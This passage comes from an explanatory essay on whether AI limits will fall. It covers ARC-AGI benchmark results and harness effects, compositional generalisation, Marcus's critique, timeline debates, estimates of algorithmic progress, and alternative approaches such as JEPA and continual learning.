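where p(y) is the probability that the model would write exactly that attempt, and ∇ again stands for the slopes with respect to the weights. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, so b is 0.25. The update makes each correct attempt more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and each wrong attempt less likely, with a strength of 0.25. Nobody has to grade the steps in between. If checking a result or going back to an earlier step tends to produce right answers, the model does it more often.

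The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this type of training alone raised a pretrained model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent.

The formula also shows that the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average and r − b is zero. The model must therefore already succeed some of the time. This is consistent with the conditions that Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) give in *ARC Prize 2025* for reliable automation with present methods, which are that pretraining covered enough knowledge of the subject and that the task provides a signal of success that a computer can verify. They consider the invention and scaling of this kind of reasoning comparable in importance to that of the transformer. Yet it built on existing methods, keeping the transformer and gradient descent,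 so a missing ability can require a less radical change than its importance suggests.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to test how well a system acquires a new skill from very little evidence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule, which might be to fill every enclosed shape with one colour, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only ideas that small children have, such as objects and simple geometry. Two people who tried the private set scored 97 and 98 percent.

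Each puzzle has its own rule, so solving one should help little with another. Chollet intended this to keep the puzzles from being solved just by training ever larger networks on ever more text, and that approach did fail. Language models that answer without extra computation still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Scores rose when researchers changed what a system does after it sees the puzzle.

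The winner of the first contest, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20 percent of the puzzles. In 2024 the best entries used test-time training, which briefly trains a network's otherwise frozen weights on the puzzle's own examples. Reasoning models followed at the end of that year. By 2025 many systems used what Chollet and his colleagues call a refinement loop, which proposes a solution, tests it against the given examples, revises it and repeats. One such loop raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the second version of the test from 31 to 54 percent and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

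ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of the first version but needs more steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per puzzle instead of thirty seconds. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to a high score on the first two versions, but that solving them cheaply still required new ideas. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent on the second version, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

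The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a handful of possible actions, and must discover what they do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a competent first-time human player takes h actions to complete a level and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is

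S = min(1.15, h/a)²

so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and a cap prevents very fast levels from making up for unfinished ones.

| Version | Result from | System | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Contest winner, program search | Contest, private puzzles | about 20% |
| 1 | 2024 | Best contest result, test-time training | Contest, private puzzles | 53.5% |
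| 1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize verification | 97.5% |
| 2 | 2025 | Contest winner, test-time training and synthetic puzzles | Contest, private puzzles | 24% |
| 2 | 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement loop | Harness by the company Poetiq | 54% |
| 2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize verification | 90.4% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch | Official harness | 0.5% |
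| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | 7.8% |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official harness | 30.2% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that sends the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two in the last rows. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses "compaction", which condenses a long history to fit. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models had used different harnesses.

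In 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* listed ways in which models failed, such as completing a level without learning how the game worked. Later that year, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that Sol scored 13.3 percent on the easier public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew long. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3 percent. At least some of the apparent inability to learn probably came from software that erased what the model had worked out.

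Better models account for much of the rise, however. On ARC Prize's provider-neutral tests, the best score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in under six months. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models, but Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels. Its weights were frozen, so everything it learned about a game stayed in its reasoning and notes. This supports the view that written memory can replace some continual learning, at least for games that most people finish within minutes.

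The Standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals that the real world lacks.

### New combinations of known commands

The ability to recombine familiar parts has a longer record. In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands such as "jump twice" or "walk left and run", each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. A recurrent network, the usual type for language at the time, got 99.8 percent right when the researchers chose the test commands at random. They then trained networks on "jump" alone and on many combinations of the other verbs, and tested them on combinations that included "jump". The best network got 1.2 percent right.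 On another test, which required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best network got about 21 percent right.

Some researchers addressed these failures by building special architectures with explicit symbolic operations, which solved SCAN completely but did not generalise easily to ordinary language. In 2022 a Google team took a pretrained language model and, without retraining it, gave it 14 worked examples that broke a command into smaller commands and solved them in order. The model got more than 99 percent right on the test of longer sequences, compared with 16 percent with ordinary chain-of-thought examples.

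Lake and Baroni's own 2023 transformer solved the "jump" test with an error rate below 1 percent. It still failed on longer sequences, so the two tests measured different abilities, and the technique had given the model only one of them.

By 2026 the difficulty had moved to richer settings. The later levels of ARC-AGI-3 require players to combine rules they learned in earlier ones, so Astra's results are evidence of progress. Contrary evidence comes from Claude Opus 5's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move when the mechanics were common ones, but scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Networks can recombine what they know far better than in 2017, but their success still depends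 on how familiar the combination is.

### Marcus's ten concerns of 2018

Gary Marcus's paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* is a useful check because it listed ten problems with deep learning before anyone knew how they would turn out. Marcus criticised deep learning "thus far" and did not claim that all ten were permanent.

Whether a remedy counts as a paradigm shift or an evolution depends on the starting point. In 2018 developers usually trained a separate network for each task, on labelled examples. Large transformers pretrained on general text changed both the architecture and the training data, so the table lists them as a paradigm shift from the methods Marcus considered, and later additions as evolution. Someone who regards gradient descent as the core of deep learning would call every change in the table an evolution.

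| Marcus's concern | What has addressed it | Kind of change | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Pretrained models pick up tasks from a few examples; BabyLM entries learn from less text | Shift, then evolution | Leading models still read far more than a child hears |
| Learns shallowly and transfers poorly | Broad pretraining; reasoning models | Shift, then evolution | Weaker results on unfamiliar combinations, as in Witness |
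| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy, such as clauses within clauses | Attention; written intermediate steps | Shift, then evolution | Deep or long structures can need many steps |
| Struggles to infer what a text only implies | Broad pretraining; reasoning models | Shift, then evolution | Reasoning is less reliable where knowledge is thin or nobody can check answers |
| Is not transparent | Research on networks' inner workings; readable chains of thought | Evolution | Nobody can fully explain an answer from the weights, and written reasoning may not reflect its real cause |
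| Integrates prior knowledge poorly | Pretraining absorbs facts; tools supply databases and programs | Shift, then evolution | Developers cannot insert a rule and guarantee that the model follows it |
| Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | Texts that report experiments; agents that act and observe | Shift, then evolution | Use of causal knowledge in unfamiliar cases |
| Assumes a largely stable world | Web search, notes and periodic retraining | Evolution | Weights stay frozen during use |
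| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Tools, automatic checks and further training | Evolution | Models still make confident mistakes |
| Is hard to engineer with | One general model, which users instruct in words, replaces many special ones | Shift | Small changes in setup can greatly change performance, as with Sol |

All ten problems remain, but most are much smaller. Transparency has improved least relative to the size of the problem, but AGI, in the sense of matching human ability, does not require it, and people cannot fully explain their own thinking either. Unreliable answers are a more serious obstacle, because an employer cannot leave a job to a system that makes confident mistakes unpredictably.

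The table also somewhat overstates what deep learning achieved alone. Marcus recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and some of the remedies do that. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote a maze solver, a model of moving guards and a program that compared its predictions with the game. Marcus can claim some credit for this remedy, but because the network wrote the symbolic parts itself, his opponents can say that the existing approach led to it.

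### Will the remaining limits fall too?

The simplest inference from these cases is that the remaining limits will be overcome too. The ARC-AGI record makes this inference tempting. The first version lasted about five years, the second took at most sixteen months to pass 90 percent, and the third went from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent on the stricter setup in under six months. In every case, changes that kept the core of the recipe were enough.

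But a high score on a test does not always show that a model has the ability it was meant to measure. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on millions of them, until few puzzles of that type are new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that something similar happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether by design or by accident. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 named the colours correctly, although the prompt gave them only as numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI. Chollet and colleagues concede that they cannot measure how much such familiarity raised the scores.

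ARC Prize deliberately made the third version's private games unlike the public ones, so this explanation is weaker there, but it may still account for part of the gain. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and the model's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder considers targeted training plausible but has no proof of it. General ability has therefore probably progressed less than the test scores suggest, but the progress is real, since the same period also brought new mathematical results.

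Memory also distorts the record, because writers like to retell stories of confident skeptics whom the next model proved wrong and rarely mention limits that nobody has removed. Lists written in advance, such as Marcus's or the one AI Impacts published in 2019, partly correct for this because they also record the limits that remain. In Marcus's case, these include frozen weights and unreliable answers. But such lists are biased too, because critics choose examples that current systems fail at, and slightly better versions of the same systems would soon have handled some of them.

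Even a perfect record of past limits would be an imperfect guide to the remaining ones, because easier limits tend to be overcome first. Suppose two of ten limits are permanent and each of the other eight has a 50 percent chance of being overcome within some period. After that period, about four have been overcome and six remain. The two permanent limits now make up a third of those remaining, up from a fifth.

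Abram Demski, who studies the risks of advanced AI, debated this inference with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski put the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50 percent. Benson-Tilsen suspected that people with such views were extrapolating from AI systems doing more and more tasks to their doing truly novel ones, and asked what justified that step.

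Demski argues that each technique raised the limit on what a model could learn to do. A model trained only to predict human text can at best do what people produce in quantity. Reinforcement learning from people's preferences, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022, raised that limit to what people can recognise as good, even if they could not have produced it. Learning from checkable answers raised it again, because a program can confirm a solution that no person supplied. To Demski, two changes like these within about two years show that companies can alter their methods when the old ones stop producing gains. This is a better argument than extending a curve because it explains why each change helped. By the same reasoning, the two techniques stop helping on tasks that neither people nor programs can grade well.

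Mateusz, who attended a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, raised what Demski calls the whack-a-mole objection. Benson-Tilsen can name a shortcoming and Demski can suggest a fix, but after enough rounds Demski should expect shortcomings that nobody has named yet. On this view, confidence that AGI is near requires a general understanding of intelligence that also deals with the unnamed problems. Mateusz took the objection from AI safety debates, where pessimists use it to argue that fixing dangers one at a time is not enough.

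Demski replies that the comparison fails because the consequences of missing a problem differ. With a superintelligent system, the first danger that its developers miss may kill them. Researchers who miss an obstacle to greater ability only get a disappointing model, so they can try again and "keep playing whack-a-mole till the end". He adds that if AI systems become good enough at research while still lacking some human abilities, they can help to find the remaining obstacles.

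Unlimited retries help only if some attempts have a chance of working. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent, a hundred attempts give a 63 percent chance and three hundred give 95 percent. If researchers never think of trying the missing idea, p is zero and more attempts don't help. Researchers must also be able to tell when an attempt has failed, which is easy on a benchmark and harder for something as vague as originality.

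Benson-Tilsen believes that the gap is of this harder kind. He argues that companies could keep fixing failures for years and get systems that do more and more tasks but are no more creative than before. He thinks children, by contrast, form the concept of a chair largely by themselves. Demski had agreed that when he asked models to prove new theorems, they produced plausible arguments containing a basic error, and that in later models the errors only became harder to spot. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 rule out that type of error, which weakens this example for Benson-Tilsen's side, but they do not resolve his doubt about new concepts.

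The two disagree less about what could happen over decades than their heated exchange suggests. Benson-Tilsen was attacking high confidence in AGI within about five years. He accepts that people can find the missing ideas given time, but doubts they will find them that quickly. He put the chance that the leading companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4 percent, because he thinks the necessary ideas take long struggle and most researchers never have one. On his view, ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many ideas.

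## What counts as a new technique, and where past progress came from

People use "new technique" for anything from a better setting to a new way of learning, so Benson-Tilsen and Demski could agree on everything AI researchers have done since 2012 and still disagree about how many new ideas those researchers had. Premise 2, that more effort brings more unforeseen techniques, is almost certainly true of better settings but much less certain for new ways of learning.

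### Tuning, evolution and paradigm shift

Tuning changes a method's settings but not the method itself. For example, developers might change the size of the training steps or the share of computer code in the training text. Tuning is a smaller change than an evolution of the recipe, which adds or alters a part, or a paradigm shift, which replaces the core.

Genewein and colleagues judge novelty partly by how much of the recipe a technique replaces, but they also class a topic as evolution if a very large research community already works on it with the biggest models. These tests can conflict. Mamba and S4, for example, would replace the transformer's attention, whose computation grows with the square of a text's length, with methods whose computation grows in proportion to the length. Genewein and colleagues still discuss them among the evolutions. They discuss world models both as an evolution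 and as a novel technique.

Community size is a poor test of what counts as a shift when judging premise 2. If a shift is defined as something few people work on, then extra researchers mostly produce evolutions, and premise 2 fails for shifts simply because of that definition. The table below therefore classifies each technique only by what it replaces.

| Technique | What changes | What stays | Degree of novelty |
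|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention replaces reading one word at a time | Gradient descent, many layers | Paradigm shift |
| Reasoning models | Reinforcement learning on long written reasoning | Transformer, pretraining, frozen weights | Evolution |
| Test-time training | Weights change briefly for each puzzle | Transformer, gradient descent | Evolution |
| World model inside a transformer | Training on video or on an agent's own actions | Transformer, predicting the data itself | Evolution |
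| World model that predicts abstract representations | What the network learns to predict, and how | Gradient descent | Paradigm shift |
| Brain-like chips with spiking neurons | The type of neuron and usually the way of learning | Layers of connected neurons | Paradigm shift |

The transformer looks less revolutionary when compared with the work that led to it. Earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they read one word at a time and carried a summary forward. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio made an evolutionary change by adding attention to such a network, so that it could look back at the original sentence while translating. In 2017 a team at Google removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. This paradigm shift was one step beyond a series of evolutionary changes, and it came from people working on a mainstream problem, machine translation.

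Switching to spiking neurons is harder because gradient descent doesn't work on them directly. They send brief pulses, as brain cells do, instead of continuous numbers, which can save a lot of energy. But a neuron either fires or doesn't, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Researchers have to substitute an artificial slope or train the network another way. Running an ordinary network on a more efficient chip lowers the cost without changing the technique.

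### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers call the factor by which a new method reduces that computation its compute-equivalent gain. A method with a gain of 4 reaches the same performance as the old method with a quarter of the computation.

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a formula for a model's error L in predicting text:

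L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D. A model with N weights in year Y performs as if it had N·e^(g(Y − Y₀)) weights, where Y₀ is a reference year and g is the yearly rate of improvement. D has a similar rate.

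A study of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The study's estimates imply that better methods made computation about 22,000 times more effective between 2014 and 2023. The computation that developers used grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it contributed more to progress than better methods did.

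Nobody has directly observed a gain of 22,000 times, and Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000 times between any two models in their data. Their g also includes gains from anything other than a larger model or more text, such as better text. The formula treats all developers in a given year as equally good.

Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects figures whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all of training, including the later stages, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The direction is well established, but the threefold annual rate that Genewein and colleagues use in their forecast could be far off.

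### Many small changes or a few large ones

Genewein and colleagues cite *The Efficiency Spectrum of Large Language Models* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) for their view that many small changes produced most of these gains. The survey covers ways to save computation and memory, from choosing training text to compressing finished models. It shows that researchers have found many improvements, but a list of methods does not show how much each contributed to the total.

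The analysis by Ho and colleagues offers somewhat better support. They estimate that the transformer produced a gain of about 7 times, with an interval from 3 to 46. Because gains multiply, researchers compare them by their logarithms, and log 7 is about a fifth of log 22,000, the total gain. On this estimate, the other four-fifths of the progress came from other sources, which could be a long series of small changes.

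In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of past progress by experiment. They ran ablations, in which they trained a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an earlier version, and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most swaps increased the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and the choice between common schedules for the size of the training steps made almost no difference.

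The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7 for all the changes together, including the move to the transformer, but the measured factor was 7.9. Even with generous estimates from other work for better text and a few other improvements, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

They propose that the missing gain appears only in large models. To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. An LSTM, short for "long short-term memory", is the recurrent network that dominated language work before 2017. If the reducible error of the old network falls as a·C^(−α) and that of the new one as b·C^(−β), setting the two errors equal gives the gain

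f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, f is the same at every scale. If the new network's exponent β is larger, f grows with computation. For example, if 1 − α/β were 0.25, ten thousand times the computation would make the gain ten times larger. They found roughly this pattern when they compared the transformer with the LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, which takes more computation to reach. But the exponents for modern and early transformers were nearly identical.

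Changing how developers divide computation between a model's weights and its training text also helped more at larger scales. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most additional computation into more weights and relatively little into more text. In 2022 a DeepMind team found, with a model called Chinchilla, that weights and text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had drawn the wrong conclusion from small experiments, and following their advice wasted little computation in small models but more and more in large ones.

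Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the computation of a typical notable model in 2023, with this result:

| Change, 2012 to 2023 | Estimated gain | Share of total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the scale-independent changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

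The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest transformer had 29 million weights and, as Epoch AI notes, the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Others quote different totals for the same work, with *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) giving 6,930 times and Epoch AI more than 20,000. The division of the gain among the changes is more robust than the total, since the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues moved the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction. But developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might bring them closer to transformers.

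Better text may explain much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model design and a public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. On a set of fairly easy tests, newer text produced a gain of 12 and newer designs a gain of 3.7. They caution that work on the designs still mattered, because much of it kept training stable or saved memory, and developers could not otherwise have used so much computation. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which can absorb more mediocre material. Most of the text came from the same store of web pages, so selection cannot keep producing gains indefinitely.

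### What this means for premise 2

If progress came from many small changes, premise 2 holds in a mild and dependable form. More researchers find more improvements, and efficiency rises fairly smoothly. But each change makes models better at something they already do. Many of them together could make a model with frozen weights very efficient without enabling it to learn a job over several months.

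If a few large changes produced most past progress, the number of published improvements is a poor guide to progress. Between 2012 and 2023, one new architecture contributed more than everything else that Gundlach and colleagues counted. The changes that help at every scale together gave a 2.6-fold improvement over those eleven years, or about 9 percent a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may similarly depend on fundamentally new architectures. If so, researchers could publish many improvements over a decade and still not find the next such architecture.

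Computation would then matter as much as people. Gundlach and colleagues point out that apparent progress can come just from making models larger. Their example is a series of ever larger "mixture of experts" transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers, because nobody has invented anything new between one model and the next. If the supply of chips, energy or money stopped growing, much of the measured progress would stop too.

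*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to those scales because computation was growing. Researchers who expect a hundred times more computation in a few years have little reason to look for methods that work best at small scales. If computation became scarce, they might look for other methods and find them. Nobody has tested this, because computation has not been scarce for any long period since deep learning took off.

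The experimental evidence suggests that progress came mainly from a few large changes, at least in pretraining up to 2023. Those changes need not be radical. The transformer was a paradigm shift, but Chinchilla's balance between model size and training data was tuning. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate that reasoning models, an evolution, brought a gain equivalent to about ten times the pretraining computation.

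### From publication to use

Important ideas have often taken a long time to produce results. Backpropagation, which gradient descent in deep networks relies on, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, working back layer by layer from the output. According to MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with only an input and an output layer could do very little. Networks with more layers could in theory do much more, but nobody knew how to train them, and most researchers gave up. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train these networks, but computers took another 26 years to become powerful enough to make good use of it.

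In the table, an idea "pays off" when most of a field first adopts it or a major product first relies on it. Other definitions would move some dates by a few years.

| Idea | Published | Paid off | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation in many-layered networks | 1986 | 2012, image recognition | 26 years |
| Convolution trained by backpropagation | 1989 | 2012, image recognition | 23 years |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2016, Google Translate | 19 years |
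| Attention | 2014 | 2016, Google Translate | 2 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2020, GPT-3 | 3 years |

Convolution applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. LeCun used convolution in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Ho and colleagues describe how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network in 2022 at its original size and cut its errors by 60 percent with modern training techniques, which shows that the 1989 design was better than its original results suggested.

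The lags seem to have shrunk from decades to a few years. This is plausible, because companies now have the computation to try an idea soon after somebody publishes it. But part of the trend is an illusion, because the table leaves out ideas that haven't paid off yet. An idea from 2014 that paid off in 2040 would have a lag of 26 years, but in 2026 the longest lag anyone can observe for an idea from 2014 is twelve years. The table also leaves out ideas that never paid off.

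The lag matters for premise 4, that a few decades is long enough. Researchers knew by 1969 that they needed a way to train deeper networks, and 43 years passed before one worked well enough to change the field. If a missing idea followed the same timeline from 2026, it would change the field in 2069. If the discovery took just as long but the lag after it were three years instead of 26, it would do so by 2046.

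It is also hard to tell at the time where a field stands. In September 2017, MIT Technology Review published an article asking whether researchers had got nearly all they could out of backpropagation. The transformer, which is trained with backpropagation, had been introduced three months earlier.

### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

One explanation for why these ideas succeeded and others failed is Sutton's bitter lesson, that methods which use growing computation eventually beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge. Chess programmers encoded the strategies of good players, speech researchers encoded facts about words and the vocal tract, and vision researchers designed detectors for edges and shapes. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then levelled off, and methods based on massive search or learning from data overtook theirs. Sutton's examples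 include the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and the Go programs that followed twenty years later.

Sutton recommends general methods that improve with more computation, but somebody still has to invent those methods. As Benson-Tilsen points out in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, it does not follow that only computation matters, although people often conclude this. Genewein and colleagues add that simply giving brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every realistic field, including chess. Programs succeed because they search efficiently, for instance by learning to estimate which positions are worth examining.

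Read this way, the bitter lesson fits the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computation, as Sutton would expect of a lasting method. The lesson also gives a reason to doubt some proposed remedies for today's limits. If researchers write a system's rules or concepts by hand, the system may lose its advantage when larger networks learn them.

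Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery" that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. Deep networks do enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. Ordinary processors of the 1990s did these slowly, so progress on neural networks had to wait for graphics chips, which companies developed for video games but which also did these multiplications very well.

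Once an idea becomes dominant, chip designers optimise for it, which makes competing ideas look even worse. One of Hooker's examples is Hinton's "capsules", groups of neurons meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. Capsules need operations that current chips and software handle poorly, so researchers could not easily train large versions. Nobody knows whether they would have worked well on chips made for them.

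Sutton and Hooker draw on much of the same history. Sutton credits the success of past methods to their generality, while Hooker would partly credit how well they fit the available chips. The transformer had both advantages. It processes all the words of a text in parallel, which is ideal for graphics chips but also causes the proven limit on models that answer immediately. If Hooker is right, the field may have passed over good ideas. Those ideas could stay unused for a long time because, as she points out, a new type of chip takes years and a great deal of money to develop.

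### Is the missing idea already published?

Backpropagation was in print before 1986. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method of calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks a few years later. Someone in the early 1980s could have concluded that AI had no way to train deep networks, because few researchers had noticed the method already published.

Researchers can also miss a good idea by testing it only at small scale. A university group usually tests a proposal on a small model and drops it if nothing improves. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that techniques that depend on scale either did not improve a small model or made it slightly worse. Anyone relying on that test alone would have rejected techniques that leading models use successfully. Ho and colleagues similarly note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales.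 Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse but would improve large ones.

Such ideas are becoming easier to test. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, an experiment as large as a leading training run of 2020 would need only about 1/4,700 of the computation of a leading run in 2026. A company could therefore repeat thousands of rejected experiments at the 2020 scale with the computation needed to train one new model. But fully testing an idea that helps only at the 2026 scale would take as much computation as training the new model itself.

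Benson-Tilsen warns that a published idea may share its name with the missing idea but contain only a small part of its substance. One example is self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, and one could argue that evolution produced human intelligence through a kind of self-play too. But evolution's version involved far richer situations than a board game, and knowing how to build AlphaZero is not enough to reproduce them.

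Pieces of the missing ideas are therefore quite likely already in print, as attention was before the transformer. It is less likely that a complete solution is in print and only needs more computation, though the history of backpropagation shows that this can happen. Having pieces in print would support premise 2, because researchers could make progress by testing and combining old ideas as well as by having new ones.

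### Companies and programmes looking for alternatives

Some well-known researchers now have the money to look for new techniques. Ilya Sutskever helped start the deep learning boom in 2012 and co-founded OpenAI, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by November 2025. He calls the period from about 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He also said that current models generalise far worse than people do, and he wants to find out why. He has not explained his method, so outsiders can judge only his record.

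LeCun has been much more open. After he left Meta in November 2025, his company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, it had no product or research results of its own at the time. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reported that its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the project "starts with fundamental research" and would not bring in revenue within months.

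AMI Labs is betting on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022. Suppose a network sees the first part of a video, x, and has to learn what happens in the next part, y. A model that predicts every pixel must guess how each leaf on a tree will move, which is impossible and mostly irrelevant. JEPA instead turns both parts into lists of numbers, s(x) and s(y), and trains a predictor P to reduce

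‖P(s(x)) − s(y)‖²

The network can omit the leaves from s(y) and keep the fact that a car is approaching. But if it turned every video into the same list of numbers, its predictions would be perfect and useless, so designers have to add a rule that keeps the representations varied.

Early results are respectable but modest. In December 2025, LeCun and colleagues published VL-JEPA, a model of images and language with 1.6 billion weights. LeMagIT reports that it matched the best comparable models with 2 billion weights at visual understanding and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* described new papers from LeCun's circle as support for JEPA's training target, but added that current models remain brittle.

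Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero released a study on 29 October claiming that a small model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If other groups confirm the result, it would be good evidence that the training target matters and that size cannot fully replace it. It would not show that such a model can write software or prove theorems, which language models already do.

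David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded the company Ineffable Intelligence to pursue reinforcement learning. He and Sutton argue in a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", that human text can take a system only about as far as human knowledge goes, so future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Making such experience the main source of learning would be a paradigm shift by the definition used here, because today's reinforcement learning refines a network that has already learned from human text. The strongest evidence for this approach is AlphaZero, which surpassed the best chess and Go programs without studying any human games, though few jobs have as clear a signal of success as winning a game.

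Work on continual learning is spread across many laboratories and mostly keeps the core of the recipe. One established method, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, protects the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. When the network learns a new task, it minimises

L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier tasks, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was to them, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Changing an unimportant weight costs almost nothing, while changing an important one is expensive. As tasks accumulate, more and more weights become important, and the network has less freedom to learn.

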